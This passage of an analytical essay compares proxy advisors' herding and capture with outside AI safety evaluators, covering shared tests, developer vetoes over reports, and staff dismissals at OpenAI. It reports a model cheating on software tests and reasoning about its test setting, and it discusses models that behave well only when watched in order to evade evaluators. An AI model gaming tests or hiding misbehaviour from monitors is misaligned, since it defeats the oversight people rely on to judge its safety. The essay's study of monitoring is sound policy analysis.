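| 1 | 87.4% |
| 2 | 87.9% |
| 3 | 86.5% |
| 4 | 84.0% |
| 5 | 81.4% |
| 6 to 11 | 80.0% |

The first two followers bring a better-informed opinion into the vote. After that, each new follower replaces an independent opinion with a copy of one the group already has. Six followers are a majority, so the other five votes cannot change the result.

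Voters keep switching from research to the advisor after the first two have done so because each saves more money than it loses. Suppose that a right decision is worth $1 million more to each voter than a wrong one, that research costs $40,000 and that the advisor's recommendation costs $10,000. Suppose also that every voter needs some basis for its vote, as American mutual funds in effect have since a 2003 rule. The third voter to switch lowers the group's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. This costs it about $14,000, less than the $30,000 it saves, but each of the other ten voters also loses $14,000. Each later switch costs the voter who makes it at most $26,000, so all eleven end up following the advisor. Compared with doing their own research, they together save $330,000 and lose about $564,000 through worse decisions.

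No voter can fix this alone, because one who went back to research would pay $30,000 more and still lose every disagreement by ten votes to one. At least six would have to go back together to change any result. This is Olson's problem again, except that what each voter withholds is an independent opinion.

### When cheaper or more open advice backfires

Malenko and Malenko conclude that an advisor improves votes only if its information is precise enough. If all eleven voters in the example follow the advisor, it must be right more than 85 per cent of the time. Their 2016 working paper gives an example with 35 shareholders, each of whom can be right 65 per cent of the time by paying for research. In that case, the advisor must be right more than 92 per cent of the time to help.

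If research costs half as much in that example, even an advisor that is never wrong makes the votes worse. As a monopolist, the advisor earns more by charging some shareholders a high fee than by charging all of them a low one. The shareholders who don't buy its recommendation have also given up their own research because of the advisor, so they guess.

Cutting the advisor's fee helps if shareholders have all stopped doing research, because following the advisor is better than guessing. But if some still do research, a lower fee tempts more of them to stop.

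Disclosure can backfire in a similar way. Suppose an advisor's recommendations are no better than a coin toss at half of all companies and right 70 per cent of the time at the other half. If shareholders can't tell which are which, they know only that the advisor is right 60 per cent of the time on average, so most of those who would otherwise do their own research still do it. If the advisor has to reveal the quality of each recommendation, shareholders ignore the worthless ones but rely heavily on the others. They do less research as a result, and 70 per cent accuracy is too low to make up for the loss, so votes get worse overall. Disclosure helps if the good recommendations are accurate enough, or if shareholders had already given up research.

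All of this depends on the advisor replacing research that someone would otherwise have done. If investors would have voted blindly without the advisor, almost any honest advice is an improvement. Many funds would have voted that way, because their managers earn so little from monitoring.

*The real effects of proxy advisors on the firm* tested the theory on company data. The advisors' influence did not change the value of shares where shareholders had reason to do their own research, and it could raise share value at companies with dispersed shareholders. The findings fit the idea that advice helps most where there is little research to displace, but they don't show the harm the model predicts elsewhere.

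### How much investors rely on proxy advisors

Estimates of the two leading firms' market shares vary. The 2016 working paper gives ISS 61 per cent and Glass Lewis 36 per cent. ISS has said it can't confirm the often-quoted total of 97 per cent. Shu, in *The proxy advisory industry*, used the formatting of American mutual funds' regulatory filings to identify each fund's advisor. On that evidence, ISS advised on 48 per cent of the funds' assets in 2021 and Glass Lewis on 42 per cent.

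It is harder to measure how many votes the advisors change, because investors might have voted the same way without the advice. Malenko and Shen (2016), in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms*, addressed this by comparing companies just either side of a cutoff in ISS's guidelines for *say-on-pay* votes, in which shareholders approve or reject executives' pay. The companies were much alike, but those on one side were more likely to get a negative recommendation. In 2010 and 2011, a negative recommendation reduced shareholder support by about 25 percentage points.

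In *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, Choi, Fisch and Kahan estimated a much smaller effect, with ISS shifting 6 to 10 per cent of votes after accounting for company features that investors care about anyway. They also found that much of ISS's influence comes from gathering facts its clients would want to know. The cutoff method deals better with facts that a researcher can't observe, but its result applies to pay votes at companies near the cutoff, in the first years of such votes, so we can't assume that ISS moves a quarter of the votes on everything.

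The advisors mainly influence institutions. A study cited by Larcker and Tayan (2024) found that opposition from ISS was associated with a 51 per cent difference in support among institutional investors, but only 2 per cent among individuals. Shu found that when ISS opposed a director, its customers were 20 percentage points more likely to vote against than other investors voting on the same director. For Glass Lewis, the difference was 13 points.

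Convenience seems to explain some of this. Both firms also run online voting systems, which they can pre-fill with their own recommendations. Among investors who subscribed to both advisors, those using ISS's system agreed with ISS 13 percentage points more often, and those using Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. The gap suggests that many investors leave the pre-filled votes in place, though investors may also choose the system of the advisor they already prefer.

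Robo-voters follow nearly all of their proxy advisor's recommendations, so they leave nearly all of its mistakes in place. Shu found that the share of ISS customers who robo-vote rose from 12 per cent in 2006 to 23 per cent in 2017. *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by John Matsusaka and Shu, describes a study of 65 million mutual fund votes. They counted a fund family as a robo-voter if at least 99 per cent of its votes matched its advisor's recommendations, and found that 35 per cent of ISS's customers and 33 per cent of Glass Lewis's met that threshold in 2021. Robo-voting had been roughly stable since 2013, so much of the difference between 23 and 35 per cent probably comes from how the studies counted.

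But most robo-voters are small. They cast about 2 per cent of the votes at a typical company, and fewer than 2 per cent of elections were close enough for them to decide the result, though those elections may be the most important. Matsusaka and Shu note that these figures leave out pension funds, where they suspect robo-voting is common, and funds that consider a few issues themselves and robo-vote on the rest.

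### Do custom recommendations solve the problem?

The advisors reply that most clients don't follow their standard advice. In 2018 the head of ISS said that it votes 87 per cent of the shares it handles for clients according to the clients' own policies. A fund might, for example, tell its advisor to oppose any director who sits on more than three boards, where the advisor's standard limit is five.

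Hu, Malenko and Zytnick (2024), in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice*, examined Glass Lewis's internal data. About 80 per cent of funds received custom recommendations, which differed from the standard ones in more than 20 per cent of shareholder meetings. The data also recorded when funds voted, which let the researchers distinguish votes entered by hand from those submitted automatically.

A custom policy was a poor sign of independent research. Among funds that entered fewer than 10 per cent of their votes by hand, those with custom policies departed from the standard advice on more than 20 per cent of ballots, compared with less than 5 per cent for those without. Many funds had evidently thought about their policy once and then followed it automatically. But funds with custom policies were relatively more likely to vote by hand at important meetings, so they may save their attention for the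 votes that need it.

Custom policies are a good answer to the charge that two firms impose their opinions on everyone, but a weaker answer to the problem of shared mistakes. They mostly change the rule a fund applies, while the underlying research still comes from the advisor. Two funds with different limits on board seats may vote differently on a director who holds four, but if Glass Lewis has miscounted the seats, both will use the wrong number.

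Advisors also respond to their clients. Shu found that they are more likely to change a recommendation if many investors disagreed with the previous one. That corrects an advisor whose views differ from investors' views, but it can't correct a factual mistake that no investor has noticed.

Companies respond to the advisors too, so one firm's checklist can shape decisions at many of them. Larcker, McCall and Ormazabal (2013) found that many companies changed their pay plans before the first compulsory say-on-pay votes in 2011 to match the advisors' known preferences. Share prices fell slightly on average when they did, which suggests that investors thought the changes were for the worse. A dominant monitor can also do good this way. *Proxy Advisory Firms and Corporate Shareholder Engagement* found that companies engaged more with their shareholders after a poor pay vote led ISS to review that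 engagement.

### How few evaluators serve several AI developers

Nobody publishes market shares for AI evaluators, but developers' documents name many of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) looked at one leading model from each of nine developers and recorded who had tested it before release. Several names appear more than once:

| Evaluator | Main subject | Developers |
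|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Scheming | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, misaligned behaviour | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | OpenAI, Meta |
| Irregular, a security company | Cyberattacks | OpenAI, Meta |

The index lists no outside tester for the other five developers' models, including those of xAI and DeepSeek. The field is therefore small, but more varied than the market for voting advice. Google also used two firms that no other developer named, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and Meta used several, including Deloitte.

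The number of monitors depends on the subject. Three outside organisations tested GPT-5.5's ability to carry out cyberattacks, so there was a fair chance that comparing their results would reveal a mistake by one of them. Only Apollo Research tested the same model for scheming, and it also tested Google's and Meta's models. OpenAI's new pilots help because METR and Transluce will also look for deceptive behaviour.

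Developers are more likely to use the same tests than the same testers. The index found questions from SecureBio's virology test in the safety evaluations of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Google ran a METR benchmark to judge whether its model could speed up AI research, and used METR's software, with few changes, to operate the model. So a developer that tests its own model may still be using an outside evaluator's questions or tools.

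### Who reuses their results?

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Journalists and campaigners reported the result in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, eWeek (2026) and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, so someone who read all three would have seen the same measurement each time.

METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated attempts at cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. The Decoder and eWeek both repeated that warning, so in this case they reused the figures carefully.

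METR nevertheless concluded that the model's skill at software and research was not far beyond that of other leading models. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so anyone who relies on METR's conclusion also relies to some extent on OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute's index depends on developers in a similar way. Its reviewers judge how well companies test for dangerous capabilities mainly from the companies' own system cards, which often summarise the outside evaluators' work. The campaign group's grade can therefore be based on a developer's summary of an evaluator's finding, and a reader may mistake the grade and the finding for two separate judgements.

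Governments share sources as well. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to the UK AISI. Many governments also have members on the panel that advises the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence on AI risks. The report (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists an employee of SaferAI as one of its chapter leads. SaferAI also publishes its own ratings of how AI companies manage risk, so agreement between those ratings and the report would be weaker confirmation than it looks.

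The best record of who did what comes from three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traced the role of all ten members. In each test, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the second, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the other institutes' guide to labelling the answers. Kenya and Canada contributed translations and analysis, but neither is recorded as running a model in any of the tests.

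Ten governments put their names on the report, but for much of the work it provides closer to one or two confirmations of the same result than ten, with the other governments helping. The network never claimed to have ten, and sharing the work is a sensible way to include countries that couldn't run such a test alone. But a mistake in the lead institute's tools could affect everyone's results.

### Would they make the same mistakes?

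Evaluators that share clients, tests and tools won't necessarily make the same mistakes, but if they do, a serious flaw is much more likely to get past all of them. Suppose three evaluators examine a model that has such a flaw, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of each evaluator's misses have a common cause, such as a model that recognises every test and behaves well during it. Each evaluator still misses the flaw 20 per cent of the time, but all three now miss it about 10 per cent of the time. Hiring another ten evaluators of the same kind would barely reduce that figure.

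The most plausible common cause is evaluation awareness. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found it in some models, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

METR found the model's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse misbehaviour. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It thought no ordinary test before release could settle whether such a model had improved or was avoiding detection. If several evaluators all reported that the model behaved well, they would add little to the first one's findings unless some of them could see how it behaved in real work.

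Models' ability to recognise tests is well established, but nobody has yet documented a dangerous flaw that several evaluators missed because a model behaved differently when tested. Measuring how much evaluators miss, and whether they miss the same things, would take a different kind of study.

There is better evidence of a shared weakness in scoring. In the third joint test by the government institutes, which covered AI agents, software judged many of the models' answers. Adan and colleagues report that this software was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had the expertise to notice problems in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes leading the test, and no Indian institute took part. Adan and colleagues say the records can't show that this division of work caused the errors.

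Researchers can also share flawed methods. A report discussed in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and exaggerating what the results meant. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took the criticism as proof that the tests were designed to grab headlines. If the report is right, evaluators who copy one another's methods could all raise the same false alarm, so shared errors need not favour the developers. But a test without a control condition can mislead in either direction, so these flaws are not evidence that models don't scheme.

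None of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index ran a *human uplift trial* on the model the index examined. Such a trial compares how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Several used the same virology questions instead, which are cheaper but don't test whether a novice could do the laboratory work. One of the index's reviewers complained that developers define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and don't discuss how they choose which risks to test.

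A gap in shared monitoring is more harmful because the models themselves are similar. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) points out that a flaw in one system is often present in others. A virology test that misses a dangerous skill could therefore miss it in four developers' models at once. The similarity also helps, because when an evaluator finds a flaw in one company's model, the other companies have good reason to look for it in theirs.

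### How far the voting model applies to AI

The Malenkos' calculations don't carry over directly, because evaluators don't vote. If four organisations find a model safe and a fifth shows convincingly that it can escape its developer's control, the four shouldn't outvote the fifth. One good finding can be enough, so a few extra evaluators are worth more than they would be in a majority vote, provided they examine different things. Extra evaluators will also produce more false alarms.

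A bigger difference is that people who rely on METR, such as newspapers that repeat its findings, give up very little research of their own. In the model, an investor who buys the recommendation could have done the research. Most people who rely on METR could not have done its work at any price, because the developer wouldn't have given them access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that even Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests. For people who couldn't do the research themselves, the closest parallel is the evidence from companies with dispersed shareholders, which suggests that a few decent evaluators are far better than none.

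Displacement is a more realistic danger for government institutes and other evaluators, which have the staff and sometimes the access to form a second opinion. An institute with a tight budget might skip a model that METR has already tested. Donors might decline to fund a second group to work on scheming because Apollo Research already does. Each decision would be reasonable by itself, as it was for the third voter in the example. The published evidence doesn't show whether this is happening.

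### What common tests are worth

Shared measures also have large benefits. The government institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), argues that trust in AI requires "shared ways to understand these systems". If every evaluator invented its own virology test, nobody could tell whether a low score meant a safer model or a harder test. A good test is also expensive to write, and using it at four developers costs little more than using it at one.

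Common measures can even help expose errors. When cheating ruined METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could still compare the model with a trend that existed only because people had measured earlier models consistently.

However, a test that everyone uses stops working for everyone at about the same time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96 per cent of the Cybench exercises that Anthropic gave it, and Anthropic said that the latest models had reached the top of nearly all tests of that type. Developers also know what is in a popular test, so they could train a model to do well on it without making the model safer, much as companies redesigned pay plans to suit ISS.

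How serious these problems are depends on what evaluators share. Two evaluators can ask the same questions and still disagree about a model if each runs it with its own software and scores the answers separately. They lose much more independence if they share the scoring tool, because an error in it changes both results in the same way. In the government institutes' last two joint tests, Australia took part and also ran independent tests, so its results could at least have differed from those of the institutes in charge.

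## How do companies gain control over their monitors?

An evaluator can write its own tests, run them with its own software and refuse developers' money, but it still needs a developer's permission to examine anything that isn't public. The developer can attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it, which is enough for capture to begin even if nobody offers or would accept a bribe.

### Capture without bribes

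The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that industries generally obtain the regulation they want. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise to influence a regulator, while their many customers, as in Olson's theory, will not. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be higher where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

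Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) examines what it costs to keep a monitor honest. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker would rather the owner didn't see. The supervisor can't fake evidence but can hide it, so the worker may offer favours in return for silence.

A simplified version fits in one line. Let B be what a company would lose if the evidence came out, and k the value to the monitor of each dollar the company spends on favours. The company would spend up to B, so the people relying on the monitor have to reward it for reporting bad news by at least

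w = k × B

Suppose an unfavourable report would cost a developer $100 million by delaying a model. The developer could offer the evaluator up to that much in favours to avoid the report, but suppose the need for discretion reduces their value to the evaluator by nine-tenths. A reward for reporting the problem would then have to be $10 million to match the favours. The owner of a company might pay that, but the people affected by AI have no way to raise the money, and no evaluator earns a bonus for finding that a model is dangerous. Its only reasons to refuse the favours are its reputation and its conscience.

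In Tirole's model, the supervisor and worker make a deal that both understand. Access can have the same effect without a deal, because the evaluator knows it could lose access and doesn't have to be asked to be careful. Access may also be worth more to the monitor than cash. A dollar in cash is worth at most a dollar to the monitor, so k can't exceed 1. Giving access to an unreleased model takes some staff time and risks leaks, but an organisation that specialises in such models may value it more than any fee, so k could well exceed 1.

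Studies of stock analysts provide some evidence that companies use access in this way. Until 2000, American companies could brief favoured analysts in private. In *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006), Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto found that analysts' profit forecasts improved more, relative to their rivals', after they recommended a company's shares than after they criticised them. This suggests that managers told the analysts who recommended their shares more. The pattern disappeared after a new rule required companies to give important information to everyone at once. William Mayew found in 2008 that analysts with favourable views were also more likely to be allowed to ask a question on companies' conference calls. Both studies suggest that companies gave critics less access, but neither shows that analysts changed their ratings to keep their access.

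People can also come to share the outlook of those they work beside, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who are an example of this. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision before the financial crisis. He found that its staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. METR's staff at Anthropic lack these supervisors' legal protection, so they have more reason to be deferential.

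A cautious evaluator isn't always a captured one, however. It may serve the public well by conceding a minor point to keep its access for a major one, and outsiders can't easily tell this from capture by the tone of its reports. The terms of its work are better evidence, because they set out what the developer could do if the two disagreed.

### Who decides what the public reads?

OpenAI described its usual terms for evaluators in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Evaluators who tested a model after its release could publish freely, but those who tested it before release needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI also had the final say on what its system cards reported about their work.

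METR worked under terms like these when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from sharing any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI also had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 the year before, and METR said at the time that none of its other reports needed a company's approval.

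A veto can distort what the public knows even if every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete six reassuring assessments and four worrying ones, and developers block two of the worrying ones. The reassuring share of published reports then rises from 60 to 75 per cent. Evaluators may also tone down a report to avoid a veto. METR's account is good evidence that neither happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it relied on OpenAI's goodwill.

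The November pilots have better terms. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms make explicit what METR had only as an informal understanding in June. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

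The rule against redacting a finding because it is unfavourable will be hard to enforce. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so a developer that wants to remove an embarrassing passage can usually give a legitimate reason. Redaction can also leave a conclusion in the report but remove the evidence for it, which makes the conclusion easy to dismiss. If Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of deception, but couldn't include the examples, OpenAI could answer that the problem was minor, and few readers could judge whether that was true. Anthropic's redactions from METR's November study left readers in much the same position.

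A stricter rule applies to models that OpenAI uses only internally: Transluce can't publish any results about them. OpenAI has reasons for wanting this, since competitors could learn from the results what an unreleased model can do, and attackers could learn which model is worth stealing. Yet internal models are the main reason for embedding evaluators. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in every released model but missed it in an internal one, the public version of the report could describe only the successes. Transluce is allowed to say that restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, which would warn readers that something was missing.

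Developers can also influence when the public learns of a finding. In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessments that include time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Researchers who find security flaws in software routinely give its maker time to fix them, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The same reasoning supports delaying publication of a method for getting past a model's safeguards. But a finding that a company's safety tests are poor gives attackers little help, so delaying it mainly helps the company, especially if it releases a model in the meantime.

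### What can an evaluator do with what employees tell it?

Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo Research's team that colleagues switched off an alarm during training. Under the rules Mowshowitz quotes, the team can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or the team establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines, the team can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

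The rule has some merit. Employees can be mistaken or know only part of a story, and a report that repeated gossip would deserve little trust. A company would also find it harder to disown a formal statement than an anonymous remark. OpenAI told NPR that it has a process for providing formal statements about things assessors learn informally.

In theory, the right to report a refusal could force OpenAI to be candid. Economists have shown that if a company can prove good news and everyone notices when it stays silent, people will assume the worst about whatever it withholds, so a company with only mildly bad news does better to disclose it. OpenAI would have to attest to almost everything, because people would take each refusal as a sign of bad news.

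But readers can treat a refusal as bad news only if companies have no other reason to refuse. If OpenAI declined ten attestations, eight to protect trade secrets and two to hide embarrassments, readers couldn't tell which were which and would have to give it the benefit of the doubt on all ten. They may not even know what the refusals were about, since describing a claim in enough detail to alarm anyone could amount to publishing it.

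When the evaluators ask for an attestation, they also reveal to OpenAI what they have heard. OpenAI approves in advance most of the employees they talk to, so it might be able to guess who told them. An employee who knows this has a reason to stay quiet. The evaluators can report a refused attestation, but they would never learn what an employee had kept from them.

### Who chooses the evaluators and what they see?

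OpenAI has the right to approve the people Transluce sends, based on security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable when outsiders handle secrets that foreign governments would like to steal. But a company might also use that right to turn away the people most likely to find fault with it.

Company audits provide some evidence that companies can get more favourable opinions by choosing their monitors. In *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000), Clive Lennox estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to keep their auditor. The result depends on how well his model predicts opinions that no auditor gave. It also concerns audit firms, which a company can replace more freely than OpenAI can reject individual researchers without anyone noticing.

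When Transluce requests extra access, it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or refused, and how this affected its conclusions. The right to publish this is valuable because if OpenAI refuses to share the records of one training run, for example, readers will know to ask about that run.

Apollo Research is already using its right to speak about such limits. Its announcement of the pilot calls these "meta-transparency" rights, and Apollo Research treats them as essential to the arrangement. On 4 December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This is much less than the four claims about training, testing and internal use that the two organisations announced in November. EconoTimes' account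 doesn't make clear whether OpenAI cut back what it had agreed to or never agreed to as much as Apollo Research wanted.

The episode suggests that an evaluator's dependence on a company affects the terms it accepts more than what it is willing to say. In September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight, and described its principles as a minimal starting point. Apollo Research has since said that OpenAI's terms fall short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, but it took part anyway. This was probably the right decision, since limited access to OpenAI is better than none, and OpenAI could have invited a less demanding evaluator. But every evaluator faces the same choice, and if they all accept, OpenAI has little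 reason to offer better terms.

A company can also buy its monitor. OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites, but Goodfire turned it down. Nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted to silence Goodfire, whose research would be useful to any developer, but the purchase would have made one of OpenAI's four outside assessors part of the company.

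If Transluce and OpenAI disagree, their agreement lets Transluce appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if the other steps don't resolve them. The committee will receive the unredacted report, including anything that Transluce can't publish about internal models. Giving the committee this report is the most substantial of the safeguards, because OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a model's release. But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, and people outside will have to trust it to act on what it reads.

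### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees whom the company can dismiss. On 1 October, less than three weeks after Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Mikita Balesni had worked on the same investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, the documents in which it argues that its systems are safe.

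OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. A week later, it said on X that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. The company has alleged a pattern of misconduct without saying what each person did. In its account to Fortune, it didn't connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

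Korbak gives a different account. He says OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

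Balesni had been working with people at other companies on a commitment to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that directors and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case seems unrelated to METR. She says OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, she had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove that access. She says she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes. All three deny leaking information for a news article about a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor.

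The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't released its findings, perhaps for legal reasons or to protect the privacy of the people involved, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. The researchers directly claim only that OpenAI fired Korbak for talking to METR, though in the popular version of the story it fired three people for that reason.

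The dismissals could weaken outside monitoring whatever the reason for them. OpenAI's staff have seen security escort METR's main technical contact out of the building, and they haven't learned which rule he broke. A cautious employee in that position will tell evaluators less than the rules allow. According to the letter, former colleagues had become afraid to speak, but the people who wrote it had an interest in saying so, and nobody has surveyed the staff.

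The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. OpenAI didn't end the work, and in November it invited METR to do more. The strict rules on speaking to employees partly confirm their fear, and Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilots' conditions unacceptable. But the letter also asked OpenAI to say clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, and the pilots' rules partly do that. An employee on an approved list who follows a published procedure is safer than one who relies, as Korbak says he did, on norms that management could reinterpret later.

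### Pressure on the proxy advisors

Companies can't control the proxy advisors ISS and Glass Lewis by withholding access, because these firms work mainly from public filings and sell their advice to investors. Companies have instead tried to gain influence through governments. In 2019 the SEC proposed letting companies review proxy advice several days before the advisor's clients received it. Investors objected that this would compromise the advisors' independence, and the SEC dropped the idea from its final rule. OpenAI already has a similar right to read Transluce's report in advance, which it obtained through a contract alone.

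Pressure on proxy advisors became much stronger in 2025. In June, Texas passed a law requiring them to warn clients when their advice takes account of environmental, social or other non-financial goals, or when they disagree with a board about a shareholder proposal without providing an economic analysis. ISS and Glass Lewis sued, arguing that the law violated their freedom of speech, and in August a federal judge temporarily blocked Texas from enforcing it against them. Florida sued both firms in November, accusing them of misleading investors and breaking competition law. By then, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also investigating them, according to press reports.

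In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directed at "foreign-owned and politically-motivated" proxy advisors. It told the SEC to reconsider its rules on proxy advisors and the FTC to examine whether they competed unfairly. The next month JPMorgan's asset-management arm said it would stop using proxy advisors for its American votes and rely on its own AI system. Glass Lewis had announced in October 2025 that it would end its standard "benchmark" recommendations in 2027 and help each client vote according to the client's own views.

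Much of this looks like a justified correction. Competition authorities would have reason to investigate any industry that two firms dominate, and ISS's consulting and its clients' robo-voting are real problems. Glass Lewis's decision could also lead to more varied votes, if clients think for themselves. Glass Lewis says clients wanted the change, which is plausible because most of them already received custom recommendations.

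Other facts suggest that the companies being monitored are weakening their monitor. The Texas law requires an economic analysis when an advisor disagrees with the board on a shareholder proposal, but not when it agrees. A law meant to improve advice would require one in both cases. In October 2025 Elon Musk called the two firms "corporate terrorists" after they opposed a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion to him. JPMorgan both uses proxy advisors and is judged by them. In 2022 both firms opposed its executives' pay, which included a special award for its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and only 31 per cent of votes supported the pay. Dimon has attacked the firms repeatedly since then. Few other clients have a chief executive with such a grievance, though JPMorgan's asset managers may have had good commercial reasons to stop using the firms.

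The pressure has probably changed the advice as well. In February 2025, weeks after the new administration began its campaign against diversity programmes, ISS stopped considering directors' sex and race when advising on American board elections. ISS announced no new evidence about which boards perform better, so politics is the more likely explanation.

Both readings are partly right, and the best way to tell which fits a given measure is to check whether it addresses a known fault. An investigation of the two firms' market power does, as would a ban on selling consulting to the companies they judge. Requiring the firms to justify their advice only when they disagree with management doesn't. This mixture should worry AI evaluators, because opponents who dislike a monitor's findings can attack it for real faults. METR's personal ties to developers are a fair subject for criticism, but a developer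 that wanted to be rid of METR could also use them as an excuse.

### Capture by a minority of clients

Critics of proxy advisors also argue that activists have captured them. Matsusaka and Shu gave this charge a theoretical basis in *A Theory of Proxy Advice When Investors Have Social Goals*. They argue that an advisor seeking paying customers can end up slanting its advice towards investors who care about more than returns, and so steer votes away from what most shareholders want.

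This can happen without any activist giving orders. Suppose an advisor has 100 clients. Twenty care deeply about climate proposals and will leave if the advisor opposes them. The other 80 would mildly prefer it to oppose them, but not enough to change advisors. The advisor therefore keeps more clients by supporting the proposals. If most of the 80 then follow its recommendations automatically, they will vote for proposals they would have rejected after reading them. Like Stigler's industries, the minority wins because it has more at stake and acts on it.

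In *Does Proxy Advice Allow Funds to Cast Informed Votes?*, Matsusaka and Shu compared the votes of American mutual funds that relied on proxy advice with those of funds that had informed themselves. They found that advice tended to move votes away from what informed funds chose and towards the preferences of socially responsible funds. This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have voted alike. Funds that do their own research may differ in other ways, and the researchers can't observe how a particular fund would have voted had it read the documents.

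AI evaluators are open to the same kind of influence, since they have few donors, many of whom share a fear of catastrophe. People who worry about losing their jobs to AI, or who mainly want cheap and useful tools, hardly fund evaluators. A movement could therefore capture an evaluator by determining which questions it asks, even if all its answers were honest. METR and Apollo Research do concentrate on the risk that models will escape control or deceive their developers, as we would expect if donors had this influence.

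That choice of subject has other possible explanations. Loss of control may be the most serious risk. Outsiders also can hardly study it without a developer's help, whereas economists can study job losses using public data. And OpenAI, which is not usually seen as part of the movement's more fearful wing, chose to focus its own pilots on alignment. The choice of subject is therefore weak evidence of capture, although the public may still be getting too little monitoring of other risks.

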